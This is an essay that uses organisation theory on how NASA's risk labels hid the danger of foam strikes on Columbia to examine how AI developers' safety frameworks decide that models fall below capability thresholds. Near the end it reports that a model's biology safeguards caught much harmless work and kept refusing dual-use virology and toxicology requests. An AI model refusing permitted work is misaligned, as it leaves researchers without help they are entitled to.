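# Ocasio's "The Opacity of Risk" and the language of AI safety frameworks

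## Ocasio's argument about language and risk

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, at the end of a sixteen-day flight, and all seven astronauts died. Times Higher Education's *Reaching for the stars is the ultimate challenge* (2005) recounts that a 1.7-pound piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank 81 seconds into the ascent and hit the front edge of the left wing, where it weakened a panel of the heat shield. On re-entry, superheated air entered through that panel and melted the aluminium structure behind it. NASA staff had noticed the strike on launch video the day after lift-off. But foam had hit shuttles before, and the mission's managers treated this strike, like the earlier ones, as something to fix after landing.

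The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which conducted the official inquiry, concluded that NASA's culture and structure "had as much to do with this accident as the External Tank foam". The Board looked beyond the foam partly for a practical reason. Investigators who look only for the broken part and the person closest to it will recommend fixing the part and replacing or retraining the person, and everyone will then wrongly believe that the problem is solved. The organizational causes the Board listed included reliance on past success instead of engineering tests, and barriers that kept people from sharing safety information.

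The Board also noticed how NASA officials used the phrase "safety-of-flight issue", the agency's label for a problem judged to threaten the vehicle or its crew. In briefing after briefing, they maintained that the long history of debris strikes contained no such issues. This was a fair description of how NASA had come to classify foam strikes, but it was badly wrong about the danger to the shuttle. William Ocasio, an organization theorist, examines this gap.

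"The Opacity of Risk", Ocasio's chapter on language and safety culture in the shuttle program, appeared in 2005 in *Organization at the Limit*, a collection on the Columbia disaster. William Starbuck and Moshe Farjoun edited the book, which has 18 chapters by 36 authors, nearly all of them business school academics. As the Times Higher Education reviewer remarked, the book is less about the spacecraft than about how large organizations manage safety.

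Dunbar and Garud, who also contributed to the book, later summarized Ocasio's thesis in *Distributed Knowledge and Indeterminate Meaning* (2009). They describe organizations that come to accept potentially dangerous deviations as normal, and cite Ocasio for the idea that an associated "vocabulary of organizing" emerges and obscures inherent risks. A vocabulary of organizing is the system of words and categories that an organization's members use to classify what they do and what happens to them. The opacity in Ocasio's title is the difficulty of seeing a hazard through the categories used to report it.

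Opacity in this sense differs from secrecy and ignorance. People at NASA knew that foam came off the tank. But a manager who read that foam loss was an "accepted risk", the NASA category for a known hazard with which managers had formally agreed to fly, would learn that colleagues had dealt with the matter. The manager would not learn from the phrase how big the pieces were, or whether anyone had tested a wing panel against one. The problem Ocasio describes is a by-product of shorthand that NASA could hardly have managed without, since Dunbar and Garud put the number of documented shuttle hazards before the flight at 5,396, and nobody can keep that many in mind one by one.

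### The theory behind the thesis

In the same year, Ocasio and Jeffrey Loewenstein set out a general theory of such vocabularies in *Vocabularies of Organizing* (2005), which combines sociological work on institutions with what cognitive scientists call neo-Whorfian research. The name comes from Benjamin Lee Whorf, an American linguist who earned his living inspecting fire risks for an insurance company. In an essay published in 1941, Whorf described how people took great care around full gasoline drums but smoked around "empty" ones, although an empty drum contains explosive vapour and may be more dangerous. Few people now defend Whorf's boldest claims about language and thought. Neo-Whorfians hold the weaker view that a language's categories make some distinctions easier to notice and remember than others.

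*Vocabularies of Organizing* extends this idea from whole languages to the specialized vocabularies of workplaces. It names five principles by which these vocabularies have their effects: social construction, embodiment in organizational practices, modularity, theorization and attentional selectivity. The plain-language explanations and examples below are not Loewenstein and Ocasio's.

Social construction means that people make a category by agreeing to use it. The best example from the shuttle programme is the word "operational". Diane Vaughan recounts in *System Effects*, her chapter in the same 2005 book, that NASA declared the shuttle operational after its fourth experimental flight. NASA understood the machine no better after the declaration, and unexpected faults kept turning up on every mission. But because the shuttle was now called operational, people could treat those faults as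 wear and tear on a working vehicle rather than as results from a test programme.

Categories are also embodied in practices, which roughly means that applying a category calls for particular actions. At NASA, a "tiger team" was a group convened to look into an event outside past experience, and the designation came with detailed procedures and checklists. The engineers who assessed the debris during Columbia's last flight never received that designation. By Dunbar and Garud's account, the managers gave their concerns no priority for that reason.

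A vocabulary is modular when its parts can be separated and recombined. In an office, for example, "leave" combines with other words to give sick leave, parental leave and unpaid leave, and an employer can add a new kind without changing the rest of the staff handbook. This is convenient, but a familiar word also makes whatever it is attached to seem routine.

Theorization is the least obvious of the five. A category usually implies some explanation of why its members belong together, and people who use the word adopt that explanation, often without examining it. Shuttle engineers called an event "in family" when it fell within past experience. The phrase implies a theory of danger, that the shuttle will survive what it has survived before. Engineers would be more likely to ask for evidence if the theory were stated outright, because it is much easier to overlook in a two-word label.

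Attentional selectivity, finally, is the tendency of a category to bring some questions to mind and leave others out. A "turnaround issue" was damage to be repaired between flights, so someone who hears a problem described that way will think about repair time and the launch schedule. In Dunbar and Garud's timeline of the mission, for example, a senior manager explored what the strike implied for the next scheduled flight while Columbia was still in orbit, but not what it implied for the crew already in space. Of the five principles, this one bears most directly on the opacity of risk because it explains how a report can be true, reach the right person and still fail to prompt the right question.

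### What Vaughan had already said

Vaughan, a sociologist, noticed NASA's language before Ocasio did. Vaughan's 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, is a study of the shuttle lost in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in a booster rocket joint. The book popularized the phrase "normalization of deviance", which Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes as the process by which departures from norms become ingrained in an organization. In the shuttle's case, NASA gradually accepted departures from safety standards because nothing bad had yet followed.

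Vaughan describes how this happened to competent people who were trying to be careful. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage followed one with damage, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Other signals were weak, because an incident arose in such unusual circumstances that nobody expected it to happen again. Others became routine, occurring so often that engineers took the pattern as evidence that the machine was behaving as predicted. Each safe landing reinforced the belief that the flaw did not threaten the flight.

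The 1996 book extended the point to language. Vaughan argued that words such as "anomaly" and "acceptable risk" lost their urgency through routine use. An anomaly is ordinarily an exception, but design changes and unpredictable flight conditions produced anomalies on many shuttle parts on every mission, so the word no longer singled anything out. "Acceptable risk" means that somebody agreed to fly, but after enough flights a reader may take it for a description of the hazard. In the case of foam, the decision itself had little basis. Vaughan writes in *NASA Revisited* that the agency repeatedly defined the problem as an acceptable risk without a proper hazard analysis.

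Before each launch, NASA put the engineers' risk assessments through a four-tiered Flight Readiness Review, a formal, adversarial examination that should have caught this. But the people at the top depended on the project groups for their information. Vaughan explains that when a group judged an anomaly safe to fly, its evidence and conclusions went up the hierarchy and became the basis for the next assessment, so reviewers ended up ratifying the pattern they were supposed to question. She calls the general condition structural secrecy, meaning that the organization's structure hid the seriousness of a problem from those responsible for oversight, without anyone intending to hide it.

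In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon called one part of that process uncertainty absorption. People pass on a conclusion in place of the uncertain evidence behind it, so later readers see only the conclusion. Suppose an engineer writes that foam has come off the same part of the tank on several flights, that the cause is unclear, and that the damage has been slight so far. The engineer's manager reports an accepted risk. A director two levels up reads that all open hazards are accepted risks. Nobody has lied, but the director isn't told that the cause is unclear.

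Vaughan's account relies mainly on the history of decisions, a "culture of production" that pushed the agency to keep to its schedule, and structural secrecy. In that account, words lose their force as a result of normalization. Ocasio mainly adds an effect in the other direction. If vocabularies structure thought and action, as Loewenstein and Ocasio propose, language also contributes to normalization. Once a mild category exists, with its own forms and habits of attention, people put the next foam strike into it almost automatically, and the strike looks ordinary because of its category.

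This may help explain why the pattern came back after Challenger, a question Vaughan answers on other grounds. NASA moved or retired the managers responsible for the flawed decisions, rewrote procedures, brought astronauts into management and began recording all anomalies to track trends. Vaughan points out that the 1986 inquiry did not address the agency's culture, that the new safety office never got the authority the inquiry had asked for, and that later budget decisions undid some of the other changes. These explanations seem right, but the term "acceptable risk" was also applied to the O-rings before 1986 and to the foam before 2003. A vocabulary can outlast the people who first used it, and even a deliberate attempt to correct it may fail. After Challenger, NASA repeatedly said at press conferences that the shuttle was experimental, not operational, yet in 2003 the Columbia Accident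 Investigation Board listed the mischaracterization of the shuttle as operational among the organizational causes of the second accident.

Language is also easier to study than organizational culture. Todd La Porte, one of the contributors to *NASA Cultures*, part of a history volume on spaceflight, calls culture a "slippery concept". Words appear in dated minutes, hazard reports and review slides, so a researcher can follow a single term from one document to the next and see when its meaning shifted.

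### Do the words only label beliefs?

A sceptic will say that this argument reverses cause and effect. NASA's managers called foam damage a turnaround issue because they already believed it was harmless, having seen shuttle after shuttle come home with it. On this view, a more alarming word would have changed nothing, since people would soon have used it in the same relaxed way, as Vaughan says happened to "anomaly". A few days after the accident, the shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam at a press conference and discounted it as a probable cause. Vaughan reports that he said "We were comfortable with it", which supports the sceptic because he did not need a technical category to express that confidence.

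In a 2012 article with Candace Jones, Loewenstein and Ocasio returned to the relation between words and thought, and gave language a causal but not a determining role. Some engineers at NASA feared that the foam was deadly to Columbia and asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, which nobody trained in NASA's categories would have done if vocabulary determined thought. If its role is only causal, the categories make some conclusions easier to reach and act on, and put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to reach a different one.

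The requests for pictures partly support this. The engineers had to show that they had a safety-of-flight issue to get the images, but they could not show it without the images. Dunbar and Garud call this a catch-22. Here a category held back people who did not share the belief it was supposed to label. The sceptic can still reply that the managers' authority held the engineers back, and that the category was only the form the managers' refusal took. One accident cannot settle this, because there is no comparison case in which NASA had the same beliefs but used different words.

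The sceptic's case is weaker for newcomers. An engineer who joined the program in 2000 would probably have met "accepted risk" in a document before seeing any data on foam. In that case, the term helped to produce the belief. Still, language is at most one cause among several. Dunbar and Garud emphasise instead that NASA judged its work by both safety and schedule. People who applied different standards interpreted the same foam strike differently, never agreed on what it meant, and did not act, and clearer language might not have changed that.

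### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Developers of advanced AI now sort hazards in a comparable way in safety frameworks, documents describing how a developer will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Many of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Someone has to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, then report that judgment in a few words to people who did not run the tests. Ocasio's chapter is about the space shuttle and came out long before such frameworks existed. No published study appears to have applied it to them, so the comparison here is this report's own, not Ocasio's or Vaughan's.

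## How NASA classified foam strikes before and during Columbia's last flight

NASA's original specifications did not allow the shuttle's external tank to shed foam. Designers built the heat shield on the assumption that it wouldn't, and parts of the shield were so delicate that lightly pressing a thumbnail against them left a mark. Columbia needed more than 300 new tiles after the first shuttle flight, in 1981. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers said they would have struggled to clear that launch if they had known how much debris the tank would produce.

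Over the next two decades NASA staff filed foam loss under several labels. In plain words, the main ones meant the following.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| In-flight anomaly | Before the next launch, a named NASA organization must resolve the problem or prove that it does not threaten the vehicle or crew |
| Accepted risk | NASA understands the threat, cannot remove it completely, thinks its circumstances unlikely to recur, and tolerates it |
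| No safety-of-flight issue | NASA understands the threat, and it does not endanger the vehicle or crew |
| In family | People have met, analysed and understood the problem before |
| Out of family | The event falls outside the expected range, or nobody has experienced it before |

Only the first label required action before the next launch. "Accepted risk", "no safety-of-flight issue" and "in family" all imply that engineers understand the problem, but NASA never established why foam came off. "Accepted risk" fits especially badly because it also implies that the circumstances are unlikely to recur, and foam loss is visible on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had photographs.

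### From anomaly to accepted risk

The largest pieces of foam came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam shaped by hand near the struts that join the tank to the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carries the crew. NASA first saw a ramp lose foam in June 1983, when a piece measuring 19 by 12 inches came off. The Program Requirements Control Board, a panel of shuttle managers, declared an in-flight anomaly, the strictest label. At the review for the next mission, the orbiter's managers reported that they had repaired the tiles. NASA then closed the anomaly, although the paperwork did not mention correcting the foam loss.

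After foam from the ramp came off again in January 1990, engineers blamed trapped gas and poked vent holes in the foam. That December, the tank's managers closed a different foam anomaly as "not a safety-of-flight concern". They stated that tile damage had not increased, although inspectors had found more damage than usual. According to the Board, foam was also first described as a turnaround issue that year.

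In June 1992 a piece of ramp foam caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history, and two NASA offices closed the issue with different classifications. Two days before the next launch, the Integration Office in Houston called the damage an "accepted flight risk". The External Tank Project in Alabama decided that foam loss was not a flight or safety issue. These classifications are incompatible because an accepted flight risk is still a safety issue.

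NASA kept using the strict "anomaly" label for foam loss through the 1990s, but its reasons for closing anomalies got weaker. The Board's history includes two from 1993 that NASA closed partly because the foam was "in family". NASA kept another, from 1997, open for nine more flights, then closed it once foam loss had fallen to an "acceptable level", which the Board says was merely the old level. This history doesn't support Dunbar and Garud's simpler account, in which foam went from anomaly to accepted risk and then, after successful repairs in 1992, to "not a safety of flight issue", after which staff no longer had to record foam losses.

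In October 2002, after mission STS-112, NASA for the first time did not classify a known loss of ramp foam as an anomaly. (Missions did not fly in numerical order, and Columbia's last flight, STS-107, came after STS-113.) A block of foam measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches had hit one of the boosters. The analysts who reviewed launch film recommended classifying the loss as an anomaly. The control board, chaired by the shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, instead gave the tank's managers an "action", which required them to find the cause and propose a fix by 5 December. That was after the next shuttle's scheduled launch on 10 November, and the deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight.

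Because NASA had treated the October foam loss as an open action, program rules did not require managers to discuss it at the launch review for Columbia's last flight, and the review documents do not mention it. The Board thought that managers might have been more alert to the strike on Columbia if they had discussed the earlier loss.

The review for STS-113, on 31 October, did discuss foam. Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, argued that foam loss had never been a safety-of-flight issue and that the ramp's design had not changed, which was wrong. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 percent chance of avoiding another such loss, a figure it reached by leaving out earlier losses. The Board counted a loss on about one flight in ten. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, questioned the tank project's argument, and the participants agreed to call foam an accepted risk rather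 than "not a safety-of-flight issue".

This episode casts doubt on the idea that a franker label would have saved Columbia. Senior officials objected to the complacent phrase "not a safety-of-flight issue" and replaced it with "accepted risk", but the shuttle then flew with the same foam and the same hazard report from 1992. In practice, both phrases had come to mean that NASA could fly. The replacement also did not last. The Board describes the review in one passage as settling on "accepted risk", but in its findings as reinforcing the belief that foam was not a safety-of-flight issue.

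### Two classifications of one strike

In the Board's account, United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, classified the strike on Columbia as "out of family". Dunbar and Garud attribute the label to the film analysts who spotted the strike on 17 January 2003. Under written procedures, the NASA and contractor engineers who then gathered should have become a "tiger team" because of that label. Instead, they became the Debris Assessment Team, with no shuttle manager responsible for them and little guidance beyond a deadline of 24 January.

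On the afternoon of the 17th, before any analysis had begun, Shuttle managers indicated that the strike raised no safety issue and that nobody needed to work on it over the holiday weekend. On Monday, someone in the Mission Evaluation Room, which provided engineering support, logged the debris as similar in size to the debris from October's strike. The Board reads this entry as an attempt to classify the strike as close to "in family".

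The official definitions could support either label because they don't specify which features of an event have to match past experience. Foam of roughly this size had come off the same ramp before, but nobody had seen so large a piece hit the orbiter so late in the ascent. The piece that came off in October had hit a booster.

By 22 January, NASA's safety staff had heard the milder label. When a headquarters manager asked about getting military pictures of Columbia, a safety official in Houston answered that he had been told the event was "in family". O'Connor, who in October had questioned the case for flying, left the decision about the pictures to the shuttle's managers.

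### Why the engineers could not prove they needed pictures

The Debris Assessment Team did not know exactly where the foam had struck because no camera had a clear view of the impact. The danger depended heavily on the location. Columbia could survive losing some tiles, but a hole near the landing gear door or in the reinforced carbon panels along the wing's front edge might let hot gas into the wing.

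The engineers therefore had to calculate the damage for a range of possible impacts. For the tiles they used Crater, a program that Boeing had checked against debris of up to 3 cubic inches, while the foam was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile's thickness. The team discounted this because the program had overestimated damage in tests with small debris and did not account for the tile's stronger lower layer. For the carbon panels the team used a formula based on ice, which predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that the panel would hold because foam is less dense than ice.

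These calculations could not prove whether Columbia was safe or in danger. Images might have reduced the uncertainty, and engineers and lower-level managers asked for them three times. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images. None did, and she ended the military's preparations. She never asked the Debris Assessment Team the same question.

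A contractor manager told the team that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. The requirement created the catch-22 that Dunbar and Garud describe, in which the team couldn't get pictures without proof of danger, and needed the pictures to prove it. Engineers at NASA normally had to show that a situation was safe, but here they had to show that it was unsafe.

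Ham might have refused a request for a photograph even if it had used the required wording. She believed that nobody could repair serious damage in orbit, and she worried that turning the shuttle for the photograph would interrupt the crew's experiments.

### The meeting of 24 January

At seven that morning the team presented its findings to Don McCormack, who managed the Mission Evaluation Room, in a briefing so crowded that people lined the hallway. The engineers stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater far outside its tested range. Their limited analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue.

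An hour later McCormack summarized this for the Mission Management Team without the engineers' charts. Another manager had already told the meeting that the crew had been told there were no concerns. McCormack said that significant tile damage was possible, that the analysis did not indicate a burn-through, and that there was a lot of uncertainty about the debris. He saw no safety-of-flight issue "here yet in anything that we've looked at".

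Ham restated this, saying that there was no safety-of-flight issue and nothing to do differently on this mission, though there might be a turnaround issue. She left out McCormack's qualifiers "yet" and "that we've looked at". When McCormack mentioned significant tile damage again, she asked what he meant, and he said that the shuttle could lose an entire tile. She asked whether that would be only a turnaround issue, and he agreed. Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert whom the managers trusted, said that he saw no safety-of-flight issue either. Ham repeated the conclusion for people listening by telephone who couldn't hear him.

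The people in the meeting heard the word "uncertainty", but an entry in the engineering log recorded only the conclusion that there was no safety-of-flight issue and a good chance of tile repairs. The official minutes, which Ham signed, left out the foam strike.

Dunbar and Garud report Ocasio's conclusion that NASA's safety categories, particularly in the Mission Management Team, served more to absorb emerging uncertainty than to improve safety. (They cite page 100, but their reference list starts the chapter on page 101.) The transcript fits that conclusion well. Most of Ham's questions were about which category the damage belonged in, and she moved on once she had an answer.

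A decision five days later is stronger evidence of the category's influence. On 29 January William Readdy, the head of NASA's spaceflight office, who had not been at the meeting, discussed an offer of military pictures with a colleague from the safety office. According to his own memorandum, he accepted the offer, but only at low priority, because the Mission Management Team had concluded that there was no safety-of-flight issue. The military took no pictures.

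### The dispute over "in family"

The Space Review's *All in the family*, by a writer who worked for the Board, describes two conflicting uses of "in family." Sometimes it meant that a result fell within the predicted range, and sometimes that a result fell outside the range but was still acceptable. A young engineer who had learned the second meaning could report an unexpected event as in family, and a supervisor who knew only the first would think nothing unexpected had happened. People also used the phrase in meetings to signal that a subject needed no more discussion.

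The second meaning was already in NASA's rules, because the official definition allowed managers to approve out-of-limits performance as "in family" if they had seen it before. Dombrowski, writing on the language of the shuttle accident reports, argues more generally that people at NASA often took technical terms to be definite when, in crucial instances, they were not.

The writer has a "vague recollection" that someone suggested the Board recommend banning the phrase. The chairman, retired Admiral Hal Gehman, apparently refused because he didn't consider it the Board's role to tell NASA what language to use. The Board asked for engineering rigour instead.

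Wayne Hale had asked the military to start planning to photograph Columbia before Ham stopped the effort, and he later helped lead the shuttle's return to flight. He wished the Board had recommended banning the term. He told The Space Review that he and the new program manager, Bill Parsons, had effectively banned it, and that he had rarely heard it since. His account shows that managers can get rid of a phrase, but not whether doing so improved their decisions, because NASA was changing much else at the same time.

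Still, Gehman had a point. An engineer barred from saying "in family" can say "within our experience" and mean the same two things. A rule requiring anyone who uses such a term to state the predicted range and the measured result would be harder to get around.

### Was it the schedule, or a mistaken belief?

Dunbar and Garud's rival explanation rests partly on pressure from the launch schedule, which is well documented. NASA planned ten launches in under 16 months to complete a stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screen saver counting down to that date. Classifying the October 2002 foam loss as an anomaly would have forced NASA to deal with it before STS-113, which had to collect a station crew nearing its 180-day limit. Assigning an action instead let the launch go ahead. The Board says only that the schedule "appears to have influenced"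 this choice, but schedule pressure explains why managers would prefer one label to the other, which a theory of vocabulary alone cannot do.

The launch schedule still influenced how NASA classified foam strikes, because labeling one an anomaly rather than an action meant that a launch had to wait. The claim that nobody settled what the strike on Columbia meant fits NASA as a whole better than the Mission Management Team, which treated the strike as minor from the first afternoon.

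Dunbar and Garud offer a remedy that does not depend on choosing the right word. At NUMMI, a car plant they discuss, managers appointed a team from all the departments before each changeover to a new model, so it was already in place when something unexpected happened. NASA formed a tiger team only after people had agreed that an event was out of family, which was the point in dispute.

A stronger rival explanation to Ocasio's is that NASA was simply wrong about foam. Managers had long believed that foam could not damage the carbon panels. Nobody had tested the panels against a large piece of foam, and the formula for them was based on ice because engineers had considered ice the only realistic threat. The Debris Assessment Team largely shared the managers' confidence. On 26 January Rodney Rocha, its NASA co-chair and one of the people who had pressed hardest for pictures, reported that the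 last case his team had analysed showed no safety-of-flight issue. If Ham had read the whole analysis, she would have found that it was mostly about tiles rather than the carbon panels.

But managers were less certain than this suggests. On 22 January Ham asked colleagues whether they could say that no foam loss would ever cause safety-of-flight damage. Lambert Austin, who headed shuttle systems integration, answered no, and named the carbon panels among the most critical areas. Schomburg wrote that a large enough piece could burn a hole through the skin and destroy the vehicle, though he expected only a gouge this time. The managers knew that foam could be deadly, but they misjudged this piece and did not get the images that might have corrected them.

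Missing evidence probably mattered more than the risk labels, though the labels contributed by making that gap easy to overlook. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's view that many signals were missing, including an analysis of trends, and that managers might have reversed their definitions of risk if they had had them. The Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) adds that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools for it.

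The closest available comparison is a flight of Atlantis in December 1988. Debris from a booster struck the heat shield, and on the second day Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. Atlantis had lost a tile, and a thick aluminium plate that happened to lie underneath may have prevented a burn-through. NASA could evidently treat a debris strike as urgent before it began calling foam a turnaround issue. But language was only one of several differences between the two flights. The Atlantis flight came less than three years after Challenger, when everyone was presumably more anxious, and Columbia had no robotic arm on its last mission.

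The labels may also look worse in hindsight than they did at the time. NASA sources told Dunbar and Garud that foam was certainly not the agency's greatest worry. Judging whether "accepted risk" was a bad category would require knowing how often NASA used it for hazards that really were tolerable, which investigators of a single accident have little reason to find out. Particular people did rely on a label in place of the analysis behind it, as Readdy did on 29 January, but the Columbia record cannot establish that they would have acted differently if they had read the analysis, which also wrongly concluded that the shuttle could land safely.

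## How AI developers decide that a model is below a risk threshold

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve AI developers that have published safety frameworks. It lists capability thresholds first among the features these frameworks share. The twelve include the developers of the most capable models, Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini).

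Anthropic's framework is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind's is the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's is the oldest, but in May 2026 the company still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that an internal body at Google DeepMind must approve a safety case before a model is broadly released. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

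| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Capability threshold | High or Critical capability | Critical Capability Level |
| Definition | An ability that calls for stronger safeguards, such as helping people with basic training make known biological weapons | High: the model could widen existing routes to severe harm. Critical: it could open new ones | A level at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards |
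| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
| What it triggers | Safeguards that Anthropic has planned for that threshold | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A safety case before broad release |
| Inconclusive evidence | No stated default | The advisory group can ask for more research | Early-warning tests should give notice before a model reaches the level |

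All three companies apply their thresholds to their own models. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version, the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. Reaching one of its biology thresholds therefore triggers the planned safeguards but does not by itself stop a release.

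Anthropic has taken some precautions against uncertainty absorption. The two decision-makers who approve its Risk Reports, which are general assessments of the dangers from its models, receive the staff's criticisms with each report, and at least 200 employees can read the full version. By contrast, NASA's Mission Management Team judged the foam strike without the engineers' charts. But Anthropic publishes Risk Reports only every three to six months, and most people learn about a new model from its system card, a document released with the model that describes the developer's tests and conclusions.

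### The biology judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and hacking, while organizations doing biomedical or security work can apply for access to Mythos.

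Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. At present, developing such a weapon would require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches CB-2 if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use it in place of that specialist to design and deploy the weapon.

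Anthropic can't reasonably ask people to build a weapon to test whether the model would help them, so it gave participants two scenarios to work on using the model, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders then scored the participants' reports. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes results from the system card that point to different conclusions.

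The model saved time. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports without it. The equivalent estimate for reports made with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had described in a system card only seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours available without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other scenario. People tend to get such self-assessments wrong, but the graders' estimate also implies a large saving.

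The plans were poor. No report on this or any earlier model had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 cited papers with only a shallow connection to the problem, and it overestimated the novelty of its minor variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but bad at judging novelty and which technical details mattered.

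Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The model's weaknesses in judging which ideas will work matter because a leading specialist is valuable largely for that judgment, and a model without it is a poor substitute. Anthropic gave a similar reason in its September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, saying that such failures limited the model's ability to replace scarce experts.

"Not CB-2" is a reasonable summary of this evidence. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision, though he says such assessments come down to "vibes" and asks how high a score would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet say in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Someone who sees only the label could easily assume the model scored below a fixed cutoff.

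The label also obscures uncertainty about what the feasibility scores measured. Teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tools, not necessarily to the model's abilities. If better software would have raised the scores, the test partly measured the software. This uncertainty matters more than a test score's usual small margin of error because a determined group could fix its tools without waiting for a new model.

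The most worrying omission, though, is the trend across successive models. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1, the previous version, below CB-2 in September, and the *System Card* (2026) for that model records some uncertainty about the decision. Three weeks later Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2, partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. This resembles NASA's use of "in family", since the earlier case makes the new one look familiar. A series of modest differences can add up to a large one, and the uncertainty in the first judgement carries over to the next. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's method will catch a step change in advance, although he thinks Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be one.

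The comparison with NASA is limited because Anthropic measured an increase and published it, whereas NASA closed foam anomalies because foam loss was no worse than before. Outsiders could compare 15 days with 8.4 and question whether "modest" was the right word.

The label also did not determine how much protection the public got. If a model reaches CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing weapons safeguards to more kinds of biology work, identify the most worrying threats and share recommendations with policymakers. But it had already put expanded biology safeguards on Opus 5.5, which it judged to be below CB-2, and on earlier Fable models. Anthropic therefore applied the main safeguard without waiting for the label, whereas NASA often waited for the label before acting. The judgement most affects people with access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

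### Stronger safeguards without proof of danger

In 2025 developers twice applied a threshold's safeguards without having established that a model had reached the threshold. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, which guard against weapons misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could give the dangerous help that required these protections, but unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer, as having High biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

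In a more recent case, in early August 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, Astra, and found large improvements in coding and cybersecurity. The company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, the higher of its two levels, and published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day.

A "cannot rule out" rule reverses the burden of proof that NASA's engineers faced, when uncertainty about where the foam had hit counted against them. Under this rule, someone who wants to release a model with weaker safeguards needs evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability, so uncertainty leads to more protection. If managers had applied the rule to Columbia, the lack of a clear camera view would have been a reason to get pictures.

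From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required its developers to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds. The current policy still asks for strong arguments that safeguards are adequate, but it has no general default for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's language about CB-2 suggests a different starting assumption from the one it used for Opus 4. In the system card for Opus 5.5, it referred to weaknesses it had considered "disqualifying for CB-2", as though a model had to be shown to belong in the dangerous category.

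That may be only a turn of phrase, but gentic.news, a small AI news site, argues that thresholds for the most extreme abilities bias decisions towards "not crossed". It would be hard to prove that a model can replace a top weapons specialist even if it could, while almost any visible weakness can be used as evidence that it can't. The site proposes intermediate warning levels, which would prompt action on weaker evidence. Google DeepMind moved somewhat in this direction in April 2026, when it added Tracked Capability Levels to its framework alongside the critical ones (Google DeepMind, 2025).

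Precaution also has drawbacks, which give developers a real reason not to treat every doubt as a danger. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked about 85 percent fewer biology requests, because they had caught too much harmless work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model continued to refuse work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. Photographing Columbia would have taken some of NASA's crew time, whereas a broad biology filter can hinder researchers every day.

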